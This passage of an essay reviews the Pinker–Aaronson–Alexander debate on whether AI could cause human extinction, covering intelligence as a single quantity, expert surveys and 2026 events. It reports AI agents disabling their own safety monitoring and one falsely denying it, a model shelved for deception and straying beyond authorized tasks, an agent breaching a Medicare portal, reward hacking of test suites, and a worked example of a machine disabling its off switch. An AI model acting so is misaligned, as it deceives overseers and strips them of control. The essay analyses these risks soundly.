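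His first answer, which he called emotional, was that the case for doom reminded him of school bullies. He felt he was being told to fear a mind "solely because it's alien and because it's so smart", before it had harmed anyone. This is a fair reply to anyone who argues that a machine is dangerous only because it is different, but it doesn't answer an argument about the machine's goals. He seems to have realized this, since he discussed goals next.

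Aaronson also disputed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a mind far beyond Einstein's could be devoted to making paperclips. He granted that such a mind was possible but thought it would take some effort to produce, and joked that he believed only in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". He argued that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, and that it helped end slavery. He treated the Second World War as a civilization-scale test of the thesis, and said the more moral side won partly because it attracted the better scientists. He added that ChatGPT has no single goal that it pursues above everything else, and that later systems might not either.

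The argument from education is the weakest part. Learning may widen people's sympathies because they have some to begin with, and nobody knows whether a trained network has anything comparable. Guy Gauvin, a commenter, made the related point that a program can store moral lessons as facts to look up without absorbing them. Another commenter, Boaz Barak, thought an AI was unlikely to hide its intentions until the moment to strike, since modern AIs "can't do anything perfectly." That was reasonable in 2023, but it depends on AIs continuing to make mistakes, as does Pinker's confidence that fake references can be spotted.

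Aaronson put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at around 2 percent, and gave it a similar or higher chance of playing a central role in saving humanity. He favored going ahead "with extreme caution". He worded the question carefully because he put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from any cause, such as nuclear war or climate change, much higher than 2 percent, and expected AI to be involved in whatever happened. In October 2026 he gave a range of 5 to 50 percent, depending on the definition of doom. That range covers every scenario in which people doom themselves and AI is one of the causes, so it doesn't show how far his 2 percent estimate has moved.

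In 2023, Aaronson and Pinker disagreed about how far scaling would go but agreed that the standard story of doom was unconvincing. How capable the machines will be is a separate question from what they will do with their abilities. Evidence of capability, such as GPT-4 or the results of 2026, bears on what they will do only with further argument.

### Signatures and surveys

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", as should reducing other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. It is now on the center's page *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. Hundreds of experts and public figures signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Aaronson also signed, 12 weeks after explaining why he wasn't terrified of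 AI. The statement gives no probability of extinction, so people who put the risk at 2 percent and people who put it at 50 percent could both honestly sign it.

Some critics suspected the companies of seeking publicity or favorable regulation. Alexander replied in 2026 that researchers without ties to the companies are just as worried. He cited *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, carried out in 2024 and published in 2026. The respondents had published at leading AI venues, and most were academics. According to Alexander, more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

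The survey question combines two outcomes, so a respondent who expected people to live on comfortably under machines they could neither understand nor overrule, somewhat as Hofstadter feared, could give the same answer as one who expected everyone to die.

It is also hard to tell whether worry had grown since the previous survey, in 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The question had four versions, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. The median answer was 5 percent on most of them and 10 percent on one. "More than half" in 2024 could be a real rise, or it could be about the same as the 2023 result for the version that produced the highest figure.

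The choice of average matters here too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that for one version of the question in 2023, the median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. A few high answers can produce such a gap. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 5, 10 and 60 have a median of 5 and a mean of 15.6. In the same study, the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered a similar question, and their mean was 50.5 percent before the event began. People who come to hear about extinction are not typical. Grace and colleagues checked for a milder form of this problem and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, though the more worried members of each group may still have been keener to answer. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that asking for a probability of extinction itself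 promotes the idea, which may be true, although respondents could answer zero.

Later evidence points to widespread concern about various risks. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes 2025 interviews with 25 leading researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, though the academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than the people at the companies. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) each chose three top concerns for 2025 to 2030, and the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8 percent.

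The number of worried experts doesn't settle whether they are right. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award know the technology about equally well, yet LeCun put the risk below 0.01 percent, less than a two-thousandth of Bengio's figure. Building neural networks is also a different skill from forecasting how societies will use them. The experts' opinions aren't independent either. Hofstadter brought up Hinton's regrets about his life's work while describing his own fears, and Hinton adjusted his estimate to account for other people's.

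The count does weaken Pinker's 2023 account of where the fear of extinction comes from. He traced it to a habit of reasoning among rationalists and effective altruists, but most of the researchers in these surveys are ordinary academics who publish at AI conferences. Whether his objections to that reasoning are correct doesn't depend on how many people share them.

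## The 2026 exchange with Scott Alexander on whether AI could kill everyone

On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker on X to a public debate about AI. Since the 2022 emails Alexander had co-written *AI 2027*, a forecast with an ending in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He complained that Pinker kept calling people like him paranoid and preposterous, and said it was time for Pinker to face someone who would push back.

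Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), published in the magazine Quillette. He wrote that debates with an audience vote reward zingers and that their results depend on who turns up. He had taken part in only one, and thought it unedifying even though his side won. He thought bets on verifiable predictions were a better test. He apologized for any unintended offence, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. He stood by the word "preposterous" for most doom scenarios, starting with the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips.

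This did not placate Alexander. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), published on 6 October, he called Pinker's public writing on the subject dishonorable, though he agreed to answer the arguments first. Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November with a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), that traced his skepticism back to *Enlightenment Now*.

### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

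The first argument in Pinker's letter is the one he made to Aaronson in 2022. He objects that people who predict doom treat intelligence as an amount of power, and extrapolate from animals to dull humans, clever humans, AI, and finally an omniscient superintelligence. *Enlightenment Now* had compared this to believing in a miraculous elixir. He repeats that intelligence is a mechanism, limited by what it can observe.

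Pinker has long defended *g*, the general factor in human test scores. In July 2022, Sarah Constantin, a friend of Aaronson's, raised this as a difficulty for his position. She asked why *g*, if it measures something real in people, shouldn't extend beyond the human maximum. Aaronson posted Pinker's answer that *g* is "completely irrelevant to AI". Pinker argued that it describes differences among humans within the narrow range they occupy. He said it has no theory behind it and exists only because scores on things like vocabulary and memory for digits go together, probably because some brains are in better general condition than others.

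Pinker compared *g* to the overall rating that Consumer Reports gives a car. A car with a powerful engine often has a good sound system too, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody can build a supervehicle by extrapolating it. He added that if superintelligence meant sky-high IQ scores, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when simple programs already beat people at recalling digits and several other parts of the tests.

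He also pointed out that *g* is one-dimensional only in the sense that statisticians can always extract a single main component from correlated scores. This is true, but how much that component explains depends on the data. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.3, the main component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.3) / 10, or 37 percent, of the variation in scores. If the tests are unrelated, it accounts for 10 percent, no more than any one test. So finding out whether abilities correlate in animals or machines requires testing them.

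Aaronson replied that he could describe a superintelligence without IQ, as a mind that exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. He thought people could regard airplanes and smartphones as mere tools only because people could still do so much that the devices couldn't.

Alexander made a simpler argument in 2026. He said that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the models will pass humans. He granted that progress will level off eventually, but saw no good reason to expect this to happen just below the human level.

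He then offered evidence that abilities correlate in other animals too. Psychologists have found something like *g* in rats, and Alexander cites a study of primates by Reader, Hager and Laland and another by MacLean and colleagues that he says extends a similar finding to birds. The MacLean study tested only self-control, on two tasks, so it can't show much about a general factor. The evidence as a whole counts against the idea that *g* is a quirk of humans. It is weaker evidence about machines, because rats, monkeys and people share ancestors and think with neurons. Alexander suggests that the number of neurons may explain the pattern.

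His evidence from AI is more relevant. He writes that, from GPT-2 to GPT-6, the models that were best at translation were also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in those skills. Pinker could answer that a 2026 car is also better than a 1956 car at nearly everything, because engineers have improved all its parts. Later language models likewise had more computing power, more data and better training. But a forecaster may not need to know why the abilities improved together. If more investment keeps raising most of them together, the next model will probably be better at most things.

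The danger doesn't depend on intelligence being a single scale either. A system that surpassed people at persuasion, hacking, planning and biology would be just as dangerous if those four abilities had nothing in common. Pinker's argument works well against anyone who infers omniscience from a rising line on a chart, but does little against someone who expects machines to overtake people in one important skill after another.

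Alexander is less careful with Pinker's record. He writes that at each stage Pinker seemed to think it implausible that AI would get more intelligent than it already was. As evidence for 2023 he quotes the Gazette interview: "I doubt it will improve exponentially." He leaves out Pinker's next words, "but it will improve", which contradict the charge. Alexander also answers Pinker's doubt about exponential growth with a chart of AI progress since 2023, and the omission doesn't affect that argument.

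Alexander's example from 2022 is fairer. Gary Marcus had found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures and, by his account, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. By October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

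### Whether a clever machine would seek power

*Enlightenment Now* also argued that being smart is different from wanting something, so a machine could have intelligence without ambition, even though natural selection gave humans both. Pinker had made the point before. The introduction to his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes him as saying that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence." He sees despots and serial killers as products of the evolution of one species of primate.

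This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence leads to ambition. But the usual argument that AI could take over rests on instrumental convergence, which requires only that the machine has some goal, not that it is ambitious. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a forum post about the 2022 exchange, were dismayed that Pinker had argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with the idea.

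Suppose a machine cares only about finishing a task and would succeed 95 percent of the time if nobody interfered. If there is a 10 percent chance that someone will switch it off first, its chance of success falls to 0.9 × 95, or 85.5 percent. Suppose it can disable the switch, but doing so takes a little time and lowers its chance to 94 percent. It is still more likely to succeed if it disables the switch, whether the task is curing malaria or counting blades of grass. It doesn't need to fear death or love power to have this reason.

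The result reverses if the machine also assigns a penalty of 20 percentage points to disabling the switch. Disabling it is then worth only 74, so the machine leaves the switch alone. Pinker gave a similar reply in *Enlightenment Now*, writing that engineers design technology to satisfy several conditions at once, so nobody would build a machine that pursued paperclips at the expense of everything else. He added that a machine brilliant enough to take over the world would hardly be stupid enough to misunderstand such a simple instruction.

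The remark about misunderstanding is weak, because a system can understand what people want and still do something else. The point about several conditions is much better, but it requires the machine to have actually acquired them. Engineers reward certain behavior in training rather than writing a language model's goals line by line, and the model may learn something else that earned the same reward. Alexander also makes this argument, according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that judges the two men's writings in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand.

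*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It sets out the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. The institute thinks that a superintelligence would very likely have goals, and that they would very likely be the wrong ones. It expects human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's.

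Another skeptic, Arepo (2026), argues in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* that people have defined the concept too vaguely for it to predict much, and that sweeping claims of this kind, made before there is any evidence, have rarely come true. Arepo, who admits not being an expert, also thinks the concept is a poor guide to AI behavior even on its best reading. The calculation about the switch is sound for a machine that maximizes one thing, but only evidence can settle how closely real systems resemble such a machine.

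### Goals and safeguards in 2026

Suppose a company rewards a model whenever the programs it writes pass a set of tests. The company wants working programs, but a model that learned to pass the tests by any means could earn the same reward. For example, it might write code that gives the right answers to the tests and does nothing else.

Such a goal is different from seeking power, but a system that aims for a high score has a reason to tamper with the scoring if it can. Pinker trusts engineers to guard against such faults when they are trying to make a product safe.

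OpenAI's products offer evidence on that. In September 2026 the company shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

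This is an excellent example for Pinker of engineers testing a product and holding it back. But a leading company had still trained a model with these faults, and a test catches only the faults that appear during it. In *AI 2027* the AI behaves well until its makers believe they have solved the problem. Nothing reported about GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it was waiting in this way, and its failure in testing suggests that it wasn't, but a more capable system might be harder to catch.

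The tests missed other faults too. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI disclosed two cases in October in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of the agents then falsely denied doing so. Another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June.

Skeptics read such incidents differently. Korman (2026) argues in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* that the Medicare breach shows the real danger from AI is a mundane one, which the companies make worse by fixating on a coming "machine god". Jerry Kaplan also rejects the case for doom in an interview with Claire Lehmann, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (2026). Korman is right that a data breach calls for better security whatever one thinks about extinction. But a mundane accident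 can have a cause that would be far more dangerous in a more powerful system, so the size of the damage is a poor guide to how worried to be.

Robbins reports that Pinker also treats AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. For now Pinker is surely right, because an AI that killed the people who run the power stations would soon stop working. The AI in *AI 2027* strikes only after spending months covering the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. The protection therefore lasts only as long as people do the essential work. Companies have strong commercial reasons to automate that work, but they can't do it overnight or in secret, so people will have time to notice and object.

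### Putting a number on extinction

Pinker opens his November essay with the killing in *AI 2027*. He notes that Alexander has put the probability of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, higher than a prediction market's odds that Marco Rubio will win the 2028 Republican nomination. He also remarks that 2027, the forecast's most likely year, is only about six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because that year refers to the arrival of extremely capable AI, and the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030.

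Robbins gives Alexander's estimate as 25 to 30 percent and reports that Pinker dismisses such estimates as "moods with decimal points". Pinker has a point, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate a survival rate, and if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Survival would also be weak evidence about which forecast was better. Someone who gives extinction a 2 percent chance gives survival 98 percent, and someone who gives extinction 25 percent gives survival 75 percent, so survival would favor the lower estimate by a factor of only 98/75, or about 1.3.

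But the objection applies to low numbers as much as to high ones. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can know that it is negligible, and calling most doom scenarios preposterous is a judgment that they are very unlikely. If two people each give a rough number, they can at least see how far apart they are. They can also look for earlier events they would bet on differently, such as whether an AI company loses control of a system for a week. Pinker recommended this kind of test in his letter.

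*Enlightenment Now* objected to talk of doom partly because of its downsides, including the psychological effect of so many warnings. An early reply, *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* (2018), argued that worrying about wasted resources begs the question, since AI deserves resources if it is a serious risk. It also denied that past failed predictions were enough to dismiss every new one. A harsher reply from another critic, *A detailed critique of one section of Steven Pinker's chapter "Existential Threats"*, accused Pinker of misquoting sources and selecting data to fit his story.

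In Salon, Phil Torres, who studies existential risk, urged readers to search *Enlightenment Now* for errors that Pinker might have hidden on purpose. Pinker replied on the blog Why Evolution Is True in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019).

### What they agree on, and the statement about Anthropic

Despite the insults, both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it, and neither wants a ban, according to Robbins's summary. Pinker's list of safeguards includes making companies pay for the harm they cause, while Alexander wants limits on computing power. Alexander's opposition to a ban is conditional, though, because he sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than humans as the alternative if research fails to make superintelligent AI safe.

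Pinker also signed the MisAnthropic Statement, which the Center for AI Safety released on 18 November 2026, five days before his essay appeared. The statement calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organizers also object that in February the company dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Next Web reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster (*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026).

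Pinker's signature suggests that he doesn't trust every AI company to make its products safe without outside pressure. This qualifies the confidence in engineers he showed in 2018, but it doesn't mean he now expects extinction. People who believe Anthropic's warnings can sign because the company is being reckless, as can skeptics who object that its conduct contradicts its words. Nine days after the statement, Pinker was the guest on *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026), an episode of Michael Shermer's podcast.
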